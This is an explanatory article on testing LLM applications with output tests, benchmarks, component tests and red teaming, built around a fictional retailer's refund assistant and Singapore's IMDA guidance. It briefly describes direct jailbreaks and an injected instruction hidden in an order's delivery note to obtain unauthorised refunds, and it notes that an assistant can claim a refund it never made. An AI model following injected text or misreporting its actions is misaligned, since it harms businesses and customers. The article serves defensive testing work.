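# Layered testing of LLM applications: output tests, benchmarks, component tests and red teaming

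## What an LLM application is and what the four kinds of test examine

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text in reply to text. An LLM application is a product that uses an LLM for a particular purpose, such as a bank's internal help desk, a summariser of medical reports or a shop's customer assistant. The company behind the product usually rents the underlying model, called the base model, from a supplier such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, or downloads one that anybody may run. It then adds its own instructions, documents, filters and connections to other software.

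Before release, developers and the outside firms they hire use four kinds of test to establish that the finished application is safe and reliable enough for its use. Output tests assess what the whole application returns or does, while component tests examine one of its parts. Benchmarks are fixed sets of test cases. In red teaming, testers search for failures and adjust their approach based on what they find. The failures each kind of test can catch depend on how the application's parts fit together.

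### One request through an application

A fictional retailer of household goods has an assistant on its website that uses the company's policy documents to answer questions, looks up orders, and can issue refunds of up to $100 by itself. Staff handle larger refunds. A signed-in customer writes that a $45 kettle bought five weeks ago no longer heats, and asks for a refund.

The message first reaches the input filter, a rule or small classifier that can block or alter it, for example by stopping a threat or blacking out a card number. The application then puts together the text for the model. This text begins with the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to answer from company policy, never discuss another customer's order and never refund more than $100. In the next step, called retrieval, a search component looks through the policy documents for passages that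 match the question and adds the best few. Here these might be the rule that customers may return unwanted goods within 30 days and the one-year guarantee on electrical goods. The customer's message goes at the end.

The base model receives all this as one long text. It can produce an answer or a tool call, which is a request for ordinary software to do something. Here it requests the order record. The retailer's software fetches the record, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Now that the text includes the date and price, the model makes a second tool call, for a $45 refund under the guarantee, and then writes a reply. The output filter checks that reply before the customer sees it. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidelines from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes much the same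 parts. It adds that in an agent, an application in which the model chooses a sequence of tool calls, the output filter may also check each call before the software executes it.

The application can fail even when the base model is not at fault. If the search retrieves the 30-day rule but misses the guarantee, a model that follows its instructions exactly will wrongly refuse the refund. If the $100 limit is stated only in the system prompt, the model may fail to apply it, or a customer may talk the model out of applying it. Both problems matter much less if the payment software also enforces the limit.

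### Why tests of the base model do not settle the matter

Suppliers test their base models heavily, but the results may not hold for the retailer's application. Those tests ran without the retailer's documents and under a different system prompt, and both can change what a model does.

*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested how models' behaviour changes when they are given retrieved documents, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Eleven models were given 5,592 harmful questions, once alone and once with five paragraphs that a standard search method had retrieved from English Wikipedia. Eight of the eleven behaved markedly differently with the paragraphs. Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions without them and 9.2% with them. Harmful paragraphs do not explain most of this increase, because 94.7% of the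 retrieved sets were harmless and the rate with those sets was still 7.9%. The model sometimes used harmless material to produce a harmful answer, and sometimes drew on what it had learned in training, although it had been instructed to use only the documents.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, ran a more tightly controlled version on five small open models and found less uniform results than the earlier one suggests. Every model was least safe when one of the documents contained the harmful answer. When the documents covered the same topic but lacked the answer, three of the five gave unsafe answers at roughly the same rate as without documents, or less often, while Qwen-2.5-7B stayed clearly above its original rate. Random harmless documents produced the safest behaviour of all, so longer text alone does not cause the problem. Qwen was the third safest of the five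 without documents and the least safe with relevant ones.

The retailer would probably rent a much stronger model than these, and in the 2025 experiment the results for the most robust model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, hardly changed, so the percentages should not be applied to current products. Base-model results are a reasonable way to draw up a shortlist, because An and colleagues found that adding retrieval mostly preserved the models' safety ranking. The Qwen result shows why the shortlisted model still needs testing with the documents in place.

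System prompts do something more specific. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models the same requests under eight families of system prompt, each at three levels of clarity, and separated two things that a plain refusal rate mixes together. Let *H* be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and *FA* the share of safe requests that it refuses, and let *z* turn a share into the matching point on a standard bell curve. Then

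*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*FA*)  and  *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*FA*)].

*d′* measures how well refusals separate unsafe requests from safe ones. *c* measures reluctance to refuse, so a lower *c* means more refusals of both safe and unsafe requests. Models differed greatly in *d′*. System prompts mostly affected *c*, which averaged 0.553 under prompts that stressed answering and 0.302 under prompts that stressed refusing, and it fell for all 13 models. More explicit instructions also lowered *c* but barely changed *d′*.

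At a *d′* of 2.4, close to the average, that shift in *c* raises refusals of unsafe requests from about 74% to 82%, and refusals of good ones from about 4% to 7%. So the assistant's judgement comes largely from the base model, but the retailer sets its caution, and no supplier's score can measure that setting. The finding is a little weaker because the three frontier models in the study were tested on only 28 to 30 requests each, and every prompt emphasised a single priority, whereas a real system prompt contains many.

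What counts as a failure also depends on the application. In *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Goh, Khoo and colleagues, who test applications for Singapore's government technology agency, give the example of a refund chatbot whose owner wants it to avoid any conversation about self-harm. A general safety classifier would pass a kind and sensible reply on the subject, but the owner would count it as a failure. They also point out that benchmarks for base models generally leave out the filters that an application puts around the model, so a base-model score can also make a product look worse than it is.

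### Why exact-match tests fail on varying text

Conventional software tests compare an actual output with an expected one. That works for the retailer's order lookup, which should return the same record every time, but not for the assistant's replies, which can be correct in different words. The same message may produce "We have refunded $45 to your card" on one run and "Your $45 is on its way back to you" on the next, and both are correct. The first reply would be wrong if it said $54, although only two characters would change.

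Ma, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications*, propose replacing or supplementing the equality check with measures of meaning: a model judge (a language model that grades another system's output), a score for similarity to a reference answer, or a comparison of several candidate outputs. To check that an update has broken nothing, a tester might phrase a request in 100 equivalent ways and require that at least 95% of the results work, rather than require identical output.

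Exact checks are still useful, though. Chrome for Developers' *Your mental model for AI testing*, written for web programmers, recommends ordinary code for checking anything with a definite answer and a model judge with a written rubric for matters of judgement. In the retailer's assistant, code would check the order number and amount in a refund request, and the model judge would assess whether the accompanying message is courteous and faithful to the policy.

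### Four kinds of test, two distinctions

In an output test, the tester sends the application an input and judges only its response or actions. Goh and colleagues recommend that developers expose the whole application through one programming interface, so that the same tests can run on any product, however it is built. They tested two public-facing chatbots with 1,600 basic prompts and 33,600 harder ones, which they made by applying attack templates to the basic set.

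A component test examines one part of the application. The tester can run the part alone, for example by giving the retriever a question and checking which passages it returns, or can compare the application with and without that part. Component tests are worth running even when the outputs look fine. IMDA gives the example of an application that answers correctly although its search fetched irrelevant documents. The retailer's assistant might say "30 days" because many shops allow 30 days, and keep saying so after the policy changes to 14.

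A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a metric and a grading method, run the same way each time. IMDA compares it to an exam with an answer sheet. Some benchmarks are public, and a developer can also write one for a single product.

In red teaming, a tester searches for failures, adapting each input to what the application did before. The tester can be a person or a second language model. In cybersecurity, a red team may also attack servers and networks, but here the term refers to testing the application's outputs and actions.

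The names of the four kinds of test classify tests in two different ways, so the kinds don't form a single sequence from output tests up to red teaming. "Output" and "component" describe where the tester looks, while "benchmark" and "red teaming" describe how the tester gets the inputs. Any test can be described in both ways, as the retailer's tests show.

| | Inputs fixed in advance | Inputs adapted to earlier responses |
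|---|---|---|
| **Whole application** | 200 customer questions about returns, each with a rule for judging the answer and any refund | A tester tries for an afternoon to obtain a refund above $100, changing the story after each refusal |
| **One component** | 200 questions to the retriever alone, each with the policy passage it should find | A tester rewords a message that the input filter has blocked until the filter lets it through |

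A team that puts 5,000 fixed questions to the finished assistant has run an output test that is also a benchmark, but it has done no red teaming (the right-hand column). That omission matters most for rare failures. If the assistant mishandles one request in 10,000, a tester needs about 92,000 independent prompts to have a 99.99% chance of seeing at least one failure. IMDA's figure of roughly 10,000 is too low, since that many prompts give only about a 63% chance. A tester who follows up odd replies may find the failure sooner, because the search focuses on areas where the assistant has already struggled. The prompts that expose the failure can then be added to the fixed set to catch it after the next update.

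### Other ways of dividing the work

Software engineers have long sorted tests by how much of the program runs. A unit test runs one function, an integration test runs several parts together, and a system test runs everything. These categories are a finer version of the distinction between testing a component and testing the whole application, and they don't specify how the inputs are produced. IMDA intends its own tests to complement these.

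Ma and colleagues divide the application, rather than the tests, into three layers. The outer layer, the system shell, holds the interfaces, the tool modules and the routines that retry failed calls. The prompt orchestration layer assembles the text for the model. The inference core is the model itself, with its settings and built-in safety mechanisms. Behaviour becomes less predictable and testing takes more resources from the shell inwards, but ordinary unit and integration tests still work in the shell. The scheme is useful for tracing faults that cross from one layer to another. If the retailer's order system writes 3 April as 03/04 and the model reads it as 4 March, the assistant will reject a valid return, and testing either part alone could miss the cause.

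Chrome's four layers are unit tests, extended unit tests, regression and integration tests, and human testing as the final acceptance check. The layers differ both in how much of the application runs and in who does the grading. They don't include red teaming, which is less of a problem for Chrome's example, a tool that suggests mottos and colour palettes for brands, than it would be for software that can send money.

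The ARIA programme of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has three levels, called model testing, red teaming and field testing. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes the programme's pilot, to which five organisations submitted seven applications. NIST (2025) defines model testing as putting a fixed list of prompts to the whole application, so despite its name it belongs in the top left cell of the grid and is not a test of the base model. In red teaming, people try to break the application's rules, and in field testing, people use the application roughly as they would in ordinary life.

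The three levels of testing gave different results. On a scale where 10 is the worst, one meal planner scored 6.30 in model testing, 3.39 in red teaming and 2.80 in field testing. A television guide that was supposed to avoid spoilers scored 2.29, 3.55 and 4.29, so its scores rose in the same order. The fixed lists were very short (eight prompts for the meal planner, three for the television guide), so the individual figures deserve little weight. Still, a developer who ran only one level would have formed a different impression of either product depending on which level it was.

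The grid also has no place for field testing, where the inputs come from people who want a recipe or a train time and aren't following a script or looking for failures. IMDA likewise lists trials with early users and comparisons of two versions on real users, alongside benchmarks and red teaming.

### Where Singapore's guidance came from

The Starter Kit came more from practice than from laboratory research. In February 2025 IMDA and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired 17 organisations that had deployed LLM applications with 16 specialist testing firms. The Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* sets out the pilot's rules. Each application had to use at least one language model or multimodal model (one that also handles images or sound), and had to be live or preparing to go live. An outside party had to run technical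 tests on the application itself. Testing only the base model or reviewing the company's paperwork did not qualify.

The 17 came from ten industries. Thirteen used retrieval, twelve kept a human in the loop, and twelve served the organisation's own staff, while the other five served the public or customers. An assistant like the retailer's, which talks to customers and moves small sums without approval, would have been in the minority.

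Participants seldom used off-the-shelf benchmarks, except to check content safety in public-facing products. They mostly used product-specific test data, and many added red teaming or simulated users. The AI Verify Foundation reports four recommendations from the pilot. Testers should let the context decide which risks to test, expect to make their own test data, examine the steps inside the application as well as its outputs, and use model judges but calibrate them against people. Examining the steps becomes necessary with agents. These recommendations are practitioners' views based on shared experience, and the pilot did not test whether applications tested this way fail less often after release.

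A draft of the kit followed in May 2025. IMDA's *Singapore Unveils Insights from World's First Technical Testing of Real World Applications* (2025) lists its four risks as hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to adversarial prompts. FutureCIO's *IMDA unveils world's first guidelines for safety testing of LLM-based applications* (2025) reported that the draft began with seven baseline tests and that the consultation ran until 25 June. More than 60 companies sent comments. Version 1.0 came out in January 2026. It added a fifth risk, bias in decision making, and divided the work into three steps: identify the relevant risks and set thresholds, test the outputs and then the components, and analyse the results.

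The pilot became a standing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. By the AI Verify Foundation's count, it had supported tests of 30 applications in 14 sectors by May 2026. In April 2026 Singapore proposed an international standard for benchmarking and red teaming, ISO/IEC 42119-8, which builds on the kit (IMDA and EnterpriseSG, *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*, 2026). A separate starter kit for agents followed in October (Chee, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*, 2026).

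## Choosing the risks to test and setting the pass marks

No team can test an application for everything that might go wrong, so testing starts with choosing which risks to cover. In IMDA's process, the developer lists the common usage scenarios, checks each one against five risks, and then judges which of the applicable risks are material. A risk is usually material if a bad output could break the law, damage the organisation's reputation, or threaten society, national security, or people's safety or life opportunities.

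IMDA gives the example of an internal medical chatbot with two scenarios, summarising patients' histories and giving triage advice (how urgently a patient needs care, and what kind). The summaries may leave out a condition or invent one. The triage advice may suggest the wrong treatment or recommend a lower level of care for some groups of patients. Inaccuracy is therefore a risk in both scenarios, and bias mainly in triage. Assessing each scenario separately, rather than the chatbot as a whole, shows the developer where to look for bias.

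### The five risks

Hallucination and inaccuracy is the tendency to produce wrong or invented output, judged against general facts or a particular source such as company policy. Bias in decision making is the tendency to make recommendations or decisions that are systematically unfair to certain groups or organisations. Undesirable content is output that is socially harmful, illegal or contrary to the policies that apply to the product. Data leakage means revealing sensitive information that may harm people or organisations. What counts as sensitive depends on the setting. For example, a customer's address is harmless in that customer's own chat but would be a leak in anyone else's.

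Vulnerability to adversarial prompts is an application's tendency to fail under common attacks on its safety mechanisms. IMDA separates an adversarial prompt into a technique, which is how the request is made (such as role-play or a false claim of authority), and a goal, which is the harmful result. The goal usually falls under one of the other four risks or, if the application has tools, is an action such as an unauthorised refund. Adversarial prompts are therefore mainly a way to cause these harms, so a team has to decide which goals matter before it can test for them.

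Most of these attacks are prompt injections, meaning text that tries to override the developer's instructions. In a direct prompt injection, often called a jailbreak, the user types the text. In an indirect one, the attacker hides it in material the application reads, such as a web page, an uploaded file or a retrieved document. A customer of the household-goods retailer could put an instruction in the delivery note on an order, and the assistant would read it when it fetched the record. The retailer has to test for both kinds, because a filter that checks only chat messages would miss an instruction in the delivery note.

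### Rating severity and likelihood

A developer who needs more than a yes-or-no judgment can rate each risk for severity and likelihood. According to IMDA, severity is higher in fields such as health, where a bad output can injure someone, and when a conversation may turn to an emergency such as suicide or abuse. It is also higher when the people affected are vulnerable, even if they never use the application themselves. For example, a patient can be harmed by mistakes in a diagnosis tool that only the doctor uses. Failures do more widespread damage when the application is open to the public, and a successful attack can spread when it is connected to other systems.

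A risk is more likely to occur when the application has more autonomy, accepts open-ended input or performs complex tasks. A human reviewer lowers the likelihood, but by much less if the application produces more than anyone can read carefully, since reviewers tire or come to trust it. Fine-tuning, which is further training of the base model for a particular use, can erode the model's safeguards. The supplier's own test results give some evidence of likelihood, within the limits that the retrieval and system-prompt experiments showed.

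The retailer's assistant scores fairly high on both. Its subject is mundane, but it serves the public, can read customers' addresses and is connected to the payment system. It issues small refunds without approval, and customers can type whatever they like.

When choosing tests, it is better to keep the severity and likelihood ratings separate than to multiply them, as many risk matrices do. If both are rated from 1 to 3, multiplying gives a leak of customers' addresses (severity 3, likelihood 1) the same score as a curt reply (severity 1, likelihood 3). Severity alone should determine where no failure is acceptable.

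Developers can also underrate the risks of an internal product. In the Singapore pilot, the testing firm Vulcan tried to extract confidential product details from a manufacturer's internal chatbot, and safeguards that held in English could still fail in Chinese. In its medical example, IMDA treats data leakage and adversarial prompts as lesser concerns because only staff use the chatbot. Vulcan's result is a good reason to run the small set of simple tests that IMDA recommends even for risks a developer considers immaterial.

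### Working down from a framework, or up from what the deployer fears

A team can draw up its list of risks in two ways. Working top-down, it starts from a comprehensive risk framework, often one tied to regulations, and rates every risk in it for its own product. Working bottom-up, it starts from what the deployer (the organisation that puts the product into use) and affected people most want to avoid. IMDA considers the top-down approach more reassuring when the stakes are high and the bottom-up approach faster, though a team that works bottom-up may later have to justify leaving some risks out.

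In the pilot described in the AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), each of the 17 deployers named the risks that mattered most to it. Inaccuracy was the most common, named for 15 applications, followed by breaches of sector rules or internal compliance requirements and by content safety, with nine each. This method brought out concerns that a general list would probably miss. The operator of a scam-checking service feared that attackers would get it to label fraudulent messages as authentic, and a Malaysian customer-service firm worried about offending religious, cultural and racial sensitivities. But security and data disclosure came up only three times each. This may be partly because most of the products were internal, but deployers who know their business well may also overlook ways to attack it.

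Goh and colleagues started with broad risks, divided them into finer categories, and then shortened the list to suit the setting. They recommend splitting a risk only where the resulting categories call for different remedies, and having legal, product, technical and compliance staff check the result. For Singapore's public service, they included political content because a government chatbot that seems partisan damages trust in the civil service. They also separated specialised advice by field, so that developers of a chatbot for teaching biology can skip the tests for medical advice.

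Software can do some of this work, though not reliably yet. *LITMUS* (Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM tool that searches published material for evidence that a given risk applies to a given use case. The IBM team tested it on 200 cases based on real AI incidents and 120 invented pairs in which the risk should not apply. GPT-OSS-120B, a language model used without the search, wrongly flagged 32 of the 120 when the prompt stated that the risk applied and 55 when it stated the opposite. The IBM tool wrongly flagged 33 with the first wording and 11 with the second. *LITMUS* concludes that the tool is not sensitive to the wording, but the tool missed 4 of the 200 real cases with the first wording and 23 with the second, so the wording clearly did matter.

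The tool also treats a lack of evidence as evidence against a risk. It rejected the risk of poor performance in a house-price forecaster because it found papers describing accurate forecasters. But the case came from Zillow, an American property company that had closed its Offers division over inaccurate price predictions. This is a serious weakness for new kinds of products, which have little literature behind them. Three experts who checked 50 of the tool's records also disagreed with one another, giving the same answers only 72% of the time on average.

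For an application like the retailer's assistant, working up and then checking the result against the five risks is probably enough, and takes an afternoon. A hospital or a bank should work down, because a regulator may ask why it left out a risk.

CREX, a start-up that turns hotels' invoices and electricity bills into carbon-emission reports, had no systematic method before it used the Starter Kit in this way. According to IMDA's *Team CREX*, the company identified three risks: invented emission figures, users trying to manipulate a report (for example, by asking for zero emissions), and customers seeing one another's data. It put invented figures first because the product is worth little if the numbers are wrong. CREX then tied the model's outputs to a verified database of emission factors and added human checks. But it had not yet started formally tracking hallucinations, so it had no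 way to tell whether the product was good enough on its most important risk.

### A different list for regulated software

*Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) proposes six risk categories for products such as clinical research platforms: factual errors and omissions, harmful or out-of-scope advice, privacy and security, bias and unfairness, instability under change, and adversarial misuse. Most of these overlap heavily with IMDA's five, but out-of-scope advice and instability go beyond them.

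Under Zhou's definition, an assistant meant to explain the settings of a clinical research system fails if it recommends a treatment, even a medically correct one. IMDA also tests applications with questions outside their domain, but places these under hallucination and inaccuracy, where a correct answer is easier to excuse. Instability means the product passes its tests but later gets worse because the supplier updated the model or somebody edited the documents. IMDA deals with this by retesting. The advantage of listing it as a risk is that somebody must take responsibility for it before release.

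Zhou also maps each risk to three layers of the software (the guardrails, the part that assembles prompts and retrieves documents, and the surrounding product), which helps a team decide where to test. The framework is much less useful for setting pass marks, because Zhou wants organisations to decide which results block a release and which trigger a review but prescribes no metrics or thresholds. Zhou has also not evaluated the framework across several organisations.

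### Hard gates and comparative pass marks

IMDA uses the term "hard gate" for two kinds of pass mark. The first allows no known failure and is reserved for severe or irreversible harm, such as content that promotes terrorism or a dangerous reply to someone who mentions self-harm. The second is any mark set by regulation, such as 95% accuracy in fraud detection, and can allow failures.

A system can pass a hard gate and still have rare failures, because a fixed set of test cases can easily miss them. IMDA acknowledges that a pass covers only the known cases, and it tells developers to fix failures and retest until none remain. A fix may work only for the prompts already tested, so each retest also needs some new cases.

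Most risks have no obvious absolute pass mark. For these, IMDA suggests that an application replacing human work should do at least as well as the people did. This is a sensible minimum if testers measure both on the same cases. The comparison can still mislead, because employees make different mistakes from one another, while an application may give the same wrong answer to every customer who asks.

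Comparison with similar products is a weaker way to set a pass mark. If every shop's assistant gets one returns question in ten wrong, a new one that does the same will pass, and the low standard becomes the norm. Public leaderboards might give a better idea of what is possible, but they still mostly rank base models rather than the applications built on them.

The base model can serve as the reference, since the application should be no less safe than the model it is built on. This comparison works well for undesirable content, which retrieved documents or a new system prompt can make more likely. It is useless for leaks of the retailer's order data, because the base model has never had access to that data.

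The obvious reference for an update is the previous version, but comparing only with that version can hide a slow decline. If each release scores half a point lower and the team dismisses the drop as noise, the score falls three points over six releases. Keeping one early version as a fixed reference prevents this.

### Why the marks come before the results

IMDA wants developers to set the pass marks before testing, so that they decide what they would accept before they have a score to defend, and can't change the marks afterwards to fit the results. Goh and colleagues are less strict and suggest that the first results can serve as a baseline for calibrating expectations. IMDA allows something similar for new products, where a quick test on a sample can inform the mark. But a baseline shows what the application does, which may have little to do with what its users can tolerate. A reasonable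 compromise is to test a sample, set the mark, and then judge the application on cases outside the sample.

A developer may still tighten or relax a pass mark after the full test if they document the evidence for the change. Suppose 98% of the retailer's policy answers are right, which meets the mark, but one wrong answer assured a customer that a kettle with a scorched cable was safe to use. The retailer should then add a hard gate for dangerous product advice. Suppose instead that the model requested refunds above $100 more often than the mark allows, but the payment software rejected every request. The retailer could reasonably relax the mark for requests, but it should still allow no refunds above $100 to be paid.

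Goh and colleagues argue that a poor score need not rule out release if something outside the model, such as a login requirement, makes attacks less likely. A team under deadline pressure will be tempted to use that argument to justify a release. Zhou recommends having different people design, run and review the tests. Somebody other than the developer should also approve any lower pass mark.

Some testers use graded levels instead of a single pass mark. Tech Edition's *Resaro and Partnership on AI push for practical AI quality assurance* describes the AI Solutions Quality Index, which grades each quality of an application on five levels. These levels give a manager more information than a pass or fail result, but somebody still has to decide which level is good enough for release.

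### Litmus and the trouble with averages

GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, offers other agencies a testing service called Litmus, which is unrelated to IBM's tool of the same name. In May 2025 GovTech's *Litmus* page still labelled it a proof of concept. IMDA describes Litmus as using 1,600 prompts designed to provoke unsafe, embarrassing or inappropriate answers, with a default pass mark of 95% safe responses, which agencies can adjust. The prompts fall into four categories. GovTech's *How It Works* lists role-play attacks under security, toxic and harmful language under undesirable content, medical questions under specialised advice, and elections, national policy and social issues under politics.

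The case for a 95% pass mark is that most users are benign, that an application should resist casual attacks and some cleverer ones, and that no application can stop every creative attack. These reasons explain why the mark is below 100%, but not why it is 95% rather than 90% or 99%. A 95% mark also doesn't mean that one citizen in 20 will get an unsafe answer, because ordinary users rarely send prompts like those in the test.

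A 95% pass mark allows 80 unsafe answers out of 1,600. If the four categories were equally large and all 80 failures fell under specialised advice, the application would pass overall while answering one in five of those questions unsafely. IMDA similarly warns that with 99% accuracy, the remaining 1% may be the dangerous cases. Separate pass marks for each risk can help catch this, as can reading the failures. Litmus also has an exception for the gravest cases, so a single piece of harmful specialised advice requires investigation whatever the overall score.

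### Pass marks for the retailer's assistant

The table applies the procedure to the fictional retailer, with invented pass marks.

| Scenario | Risk | Severity / likelihood | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer asks about returns or guarantees | Hallucination and inaccuracy | Medium / high | At least 98% of answers correct, and no fewer than trained staff achieve; hard gate on dangerous product advice |
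| The assistant looks up an order | Data leakage | High / low | Hard gate: no detail of another customer's order |
| The assistant decides on a refund | Bias in decision making | Medium / medium | Same decision in at least 99% of paired requests that differ only in the customer's name or fluency |
| A customer, or text hidden in an order record, pushes for a refund above $100 | Adversarial prompts, direct and indirect | High / medium | Hard gate: no such payment; the model requests one in at most 2% of attempts |
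| A customer is abusive or mentions self-harm | Undesirable content | High / low | Hard gate on illegal content and dangerous replies; at least 98% of other replies within company policy |
| A customer makes an ordinary, legitimate request | Over-refusal | Medium / medium | The assistant refuses at most 2% |

The retailer can turn a rating into a pass mark by working back from the number of failures it could handle. If customers ask 20,000 policy questions a month, 98% accuracy leaves 400 wrong answers and 99.5% leaves 100. Whether 400 is tolerable depends on how many of those customers complain and how much it costs staff to correct the errors. This calculation works only if the test questions resemble real ones, so it does not apply to the attack row. Whether a measured score really clears its pass mark is a separate, statistical question.

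The data-leakage row has a hard gate despite its low likelihood, because nobody can take back a disclosed address.

Over-refusal needs its own pass mark, although it is not one of the five risks. Goh and colleagues warn that safety scores do not measure usefulness, and an assistant that refused every message could score 100% on a test like Litmus. The AI Verify Foundation reports that, in the pilot, Changi Airport measured how many of the requests its chatbot refused were ones it should have answered. Without such a mark, the retailer could most easily meet the others by making the assistant refuse more.

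## Writing output tests for each risk

Each row of the retailer's table needs test cases. A test case is one input, or one scripted conversation, and a rule for judging the result. If the application looks things up or takes actions, the tester also has to set the starting conditions. The kettle question has a right answer only if the test account contains a $45 kettle order that is five weeks old on the day of the test. If the purchase date were fixed, the order would eventually fall outside the one-year guarantee, and the test would count a correct refusal as a failure.

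### Where the test cases come from

A team that makes its own test data, as the AI Verify Foundation recommends, will probably have to combine several sources, because each one is incomplete.

Real customer questions are the best starting point, since nobody has to guess what customers ask or how they phrase it. The retailer can take them from old emails and chats with its staff, after removing names and addresses. But most will be about common, easy matters, and people may write differently to a machine.

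Experts can supply the rare and serious cases. IMDA advises developers to include questions where a mistake would have severe consequences, such as those about medical doses or legally binding steps, and to involve specialists in writing them. At the retailer, the specialist could be someone who handles safety complaints and knows that a customer with a scorched cable may only mention a funny smell.

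A language model can also generate cases from the knowledge base, the documents that the application searches. Given the page on guarantees, it writes a question and the matching answer. This quickly covers every page, but the questions tend to borrow the page's wording, which makes the page easy to find. The policy may refer to "electrical goods that develop a fault", while a customer writes "kettle's dead, what now". Generated questions also never cover topics missing from the documents. When the testing firm AIDX tested a public health chatbot for Synapxe, Singapore's health-technology agency, the test showed, according to IMDA, that synthetic prompts were not enough without realistic user behaviour.

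The tester can then make variants of each case by rephrasing it, adding typos or translating it. The judging rule stays the same, so variants take little extra work. If the application works in several languages, the tester should use the same cases in each. Otherwise a lower score in Chinese might only mean that the Chinese questions were harder. Native speakers should check the translations and add local expressions, because people often use slang or euphemisms for drugs and other sensitive subjects.

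As a rule of thumb, IMDA recommends at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow subject and 100 to 200 for a wider one. Guarantees on electrical goods would be a narrow subject, while everything customers ask about returns, deliveries and orders would be a wide one. These numbers are enough to cover a subject but not to measure performance precisely. With 50 cases, one wrong answer gives a score of 98% and two give 96%, so if the pass mark is 98%, a single answer can decide whether the application passes.

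Variants don't add much to the count either. Forty questions with four variants each make 200 prompts, but if the assistant gets the guarantee rule wrong, it will probably fail all five versions of the question about it. Running a small sample first is sensible because the first 20 replies often show that a judging rule is unclear or that a test account lacks an order.

### Testing by the route that users take

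The retailer's engineers could send their questions straight to the model supplier's API, with the system prompt attached. This is quick, but it would skip the input filter, the document search and the sign-in check.

Even a general chatbot can give different answers depending on how testers connect to it. In January 2024 about 50 election officials, researchers, journalists and others tested five leading models on questions that voters might ask, and rated half the answers inaccurate. The organisers explained in the Las Vegas Sun that they had connected to the models through developer interfaces, which don't always give the same answers as the chatbots' websites. They pointed out that the chatbots and other AI services run on these interfaces.

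That is a good reason to test the interfaces if the question is what developers have to build on. The results are weaker evidence of what a voter would have read, because a company can add instructions, web search or election warnings on its own site. The organisers could have measured the difference by putting some of the same questions to the websites. The 2024 models are out of date, but the same objection applies to any test that uses a developer interface.

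A programming interface is still the only practical way to run thousands of cases. Exposing the whole application through one interface, as Goh and colleagues advise, solves the problem, provided that test messages pass through every part that a customer's message would. The retailer can check this by typing 50 of its cases into the website. If the website repeatedly refuses requests that succeed through the interface, the interface is bypassing part of the application. Testers should also sign in as ordinary customers, because a staff account may have access to records that a customer can't see.

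### Accuracy: splitting an answer into claims

A reply to a refund request usually makes several statements, some of which may be wrong. IMDA recommends splitting a long answer into short, separate claims, by hand or with a language model, and checking each one. Precision is the share of the answer's claims that are accurate. Completeness, also called recall, is the share of the required information that the answer contains.

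Suppose the expected answer to the kettle question makes four claims: the guarantee covers the kettle, the shop has refunded $45, the money goes back to the card the customer paid with, and it arrives within five working days. The assistant's reply makes five.

| Claim in the assistant's reply | Accurate? | In the expected answer? |
|---|---|---|
| The one-year guarantee covers the kettle | Yes | Yes |
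| The shop has refunded $45 | Yes | Yes |
| The money will arrive within two working days | No | No |
| Customers may return unwanted goods within 30 days | Yes | No |
| Orders above $50 ship free | Yes | No |

Four of the five claims are accurate, and the reply correctly states two of the four expected ones:

precision = accurate claims in the reply ÷ all claims in the reply = 4 ÷ 5 = 80%

completeness = expected claims that the reply states correctly ÷ all expected claims = 2 ÷ 4 = 50%

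In the completeness formula printed in IMDA's Starter Kit, the numerator is instead the number of accurate claims in the reply. Dividing this by the number of claims in the expected answer gives 4 ÷ 4, or 100%, because the remarks about unwanted goods and free shipping offset the missing card and the wrong arrival date. One more true but irrelevant remark would raise the score to 125%. The kit's definition in words is correct, but the printed formula matches it only when every accurate claim in the reply also appears in the expected answer. Otherwise, an application can raise its score by padding its replies.

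Even the right formula counts each claim equally, so a wrong arrival date lowers the score as much as a wrong amount. The tester can mark the claims that must be right, such as the amount and the decision, and fail any reply that gets one of them wrong. For a claim about an action, the tester should also check the payment record, because an assistant can write that it has refunded $45 without having done so.

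IMDA suggests that a question-answering application may put precision first, since users can ask again if something is missing, whereas a tool that finds the relevant clauses in a contract needs to find them all. But users ask again only if they notice that something is missing. The States United Democracy Center (2026) examined nearly 1,000 AI-generated answers about elections and found that the platforms directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time. An answer without that referral can still have perfect precision. A tester who thinks voters need the referral should include it in the expected answer, so that leaving it out lowers the completeness score.

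#### Two summarising tools

Tookitaki, a Singaporean company, sells banks a platform for detecting money laundering. The platform's generative AI suite, FinMate, writes a narrative of each suspicious case and includes a chatbot for investigators (AI Verify Foundation, *Tookitaki X Resaro*, 2025). An invented amount or name in a narrative could lead a bank to the wrong decision.

The testing firm Resaro checked FinMate's narratives with 400 cases: 200 in English, 100 in Mandarin and 100 containing realistic errors such as missing values and contradictory figures. It built the cases from a sample of high-risk alerts, so it knew the correct facts. A language model then extracted the facts from each narrative, and Resaro compared the amounts, dates, names and critical instructions with the correct ones.

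The cases with errors are probably the most useful part of this design, since real alerts often have gaps and a language model may fill them with something plausible. IMDA's account gives no scores and mentions only precision as a measure. A narrative could leave out the largest transfer and still have perfect precision, so a bank would also want to measure completeness. Resaro reported that the same model could pass or fail hallucination tests in different systems, depending on the prompt's structure and the subject matter.

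GPT-Legal, which the Singapore Academy of Law developed with IMDA, summarises court judgments. Its developers measured accuracy in three ways. They checked legal wording with ROUGE scores, which count the words and phrases that a summary shares with a reference summary. They used a second score to assess whether each sentence of the summary matched the meaning of the judgment. People then read the summaries for subtler errors.

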